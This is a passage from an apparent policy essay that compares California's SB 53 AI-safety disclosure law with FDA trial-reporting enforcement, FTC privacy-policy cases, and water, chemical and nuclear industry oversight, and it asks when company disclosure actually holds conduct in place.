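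More recent figures suggest some improvement, though they measure different things. FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered had no results, compared with 36% in the 2019 data. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that sponsors of studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 still took more than a year, on average, to post results.

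The FDA's enforcement of clinical trial reporting rules has remained light. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists the formal notices and shows no fine for any of them. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency refused a campaign group's petition to impose fines, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its preliminary notices. It sent its most recent noncompliance letters in October 2026, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

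Yet the FDA's preliminary notices about missing trial results seem to work. *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021) examined 57 of them. More than 90% of the recipients then supplied the missing information, and those who submitted results typically took about three weeks. There was no comparison group, so some of these sponsors might have reported anyway, but three weeks is fast for sponsors that had already missed a legal deadline.

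A letter might be enough partly because many sponsors weren't hiding anything. In Wicks and Clissold's experience, most failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible. But the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accuses companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Both are probably right about some sponsors, and a reminder is more likely to work on the disorganised ones.

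Public criticism without enforcement did less. Doctors and patients can't easily notice that a trial they have never heard of is missing, so mostly researchers noticed the registry's gaps. DeVito and colleagues described their public tracker of overdue trials in 2018, but the share of trials with results reported on time stayed flat through September 2019. Critics may have more influence over AI developers, which are few and famous, than over thousands of little-known trial sponsors.

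The trial record suggests that the size of SB 53's fines is a poor measure of the law. At the rate in force when DeVito and colleagues wrote, a sponsor that was a year late in reporting one trial could have owed about $4.4 million, more than four times California's maximum for a single violation. Most sponsors still missed the deadline. As in the simple games, a fine has little effect if companies don't expect to pay it.

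California has only a handful of large developers to watch, so its Attorney General could write to all of them much more easily than the FDA can write to everyone it oversees. But letters work best when the violation is obvious. Outsiders can see that a trial's results or a system card are missing, but not that a developer has skipped a promised test. The success of the FDA's letters is therefore a good reason to expect California to get missing documents published, but not to expect it to catch broken safety promises.

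### Privacy policies that companies wrote themselves

Privacy policies are the closest parallel to safety frameworks, because companies choose most of the promises they contain, and the government can punish companies that break those promises. The US has no general federal privacy law. Instead, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and it treats a broken privacy promise as deception. In its first internet privacy case, in 1998, it accused the web-hosting company GeoCities of giving members' personal information to marketers after promising not to do so without permission.

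The FTC can enforce the promises in privacy policies even though few people read them. If a journalist, a researcher or a former employee notices that a company is breaking its promise, the FTC can act for everyone. The main weakness is that the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order, and can seek a penalty if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 and agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. The penalty was serious even for Facebook, but it came seven years after the order.

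In *Privacy Policies over Time*, Amos, Acar and colleagues (2021) collected about a million privacy policies from more than 130,000 websites, covering over two decades. The policies had doubled in length, and their typical reading level had risen by a full school grade. They often failed to mention common tracking technologies, so the extra length didn't necessarily make them more informative.

Two decades of enforcement didn't produce short, clear promises. The trend is consistent with enforcement having made companies write longer, more cautious documents, but it doesn't establish that. Companies were also doing more with personal data, and European privacy law required them to explain more. A long policy can also be precise, so the added length doesn't show that policies became vaguer.

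The FTC's approach applies fairly directly to AI, and California makes a similar argument about deceptive safety promises in its lawsuit against OpenAI. But like SB 53's duty to comply, this approach does little to constrain a company that makes few or weak promises.

The FTC has gone further than SB 53 by limiting a company's ability to change its promises retroactively, an approach AI regulators could copy. In 2004, it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading program. Gateway had promised not to share customers' information, then rewrote its policy to allow sharing and applied the new version to information it had already collected. The FTC treated this as unfair. Under the settlement, Gateway could still change its policy for new data, but it needed customers' consent to apply such changes to data it already had.

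A similar rule for AI would keep each model under the safety framework in force when its training began, so that developers couldn't rewrite a promise when it became inconvenient. The developer in the earlier example would still have had to complete the other three weeks of biological testing. The rule would sometimes force a developer to finish a test it had good reason to abandon, so it would need an exception that someone other than the developer could grant. Developers could still correct their frameworks for future models.

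### When disclosure held conduct in place

Disclosure worked best for drinking water, where several conditions favoured it. The table lists the conditions that seem to have mattered across the four industries.

| Condition | Evidence from other industries | Large AI developers under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The company can't lower the standard it reports against | Water suppliers faced fixed limits and improved; chemical companies set their own targets, and members did no better than non-members | Not met, since developers can revise their own frameworks |
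| Outsiders can detect a failure | Researchers could count emissions and overdue trials | Met for missing documents, but rarely for skipped safeguards |
| Someone follows up on failures | Most trial sponsors that received a letter reported; many that didn't stayed silent | Uncertain, with no public penalty so far |
| Companies gain little by falling short | Water suppliers had no rivals to lose customers to | Not met for expensive safeguards such as long pauses |

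Four cases can't establish which of these conditions is essential. The water industry, for example, had both fixed standards and a lack of competition, so either could explain much of its success. The evidence that follow-up matters is somewhat better, because sponsors under the same law behaved so differently after a letter from the FDA, although the agency chose which ones to contact.

Disclosure laws can work without punishment by customers. Water customers had almost no way to punish their supplier, yet violations still fell. This matters for AI because customers may not care if a developer weakens its safety framework, in which case someone else has to put pressure on the developer. According to the Tuck School of Business, King found that effective self-regulation relies on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and on impartial checks, often by third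 parties.

The American nuclear industry has only a few companies, and a federal regulator backed its self-regulation. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that assessed its own members' safety. The institute could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had the power to close a plant. It twice gave the commission its private assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Members therefore had good reason to take a bad assessment seriously.

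Frontier AI has few enough companies for a similar arrangement, and an accident at one could damage them all, as it would in the nuclear industry. But regulation had also reduced economic competition between nuclear operators. An AI industry body would have to persuade its members to report problems, and perhaps delay models, while their rivals were trying to overtake them.
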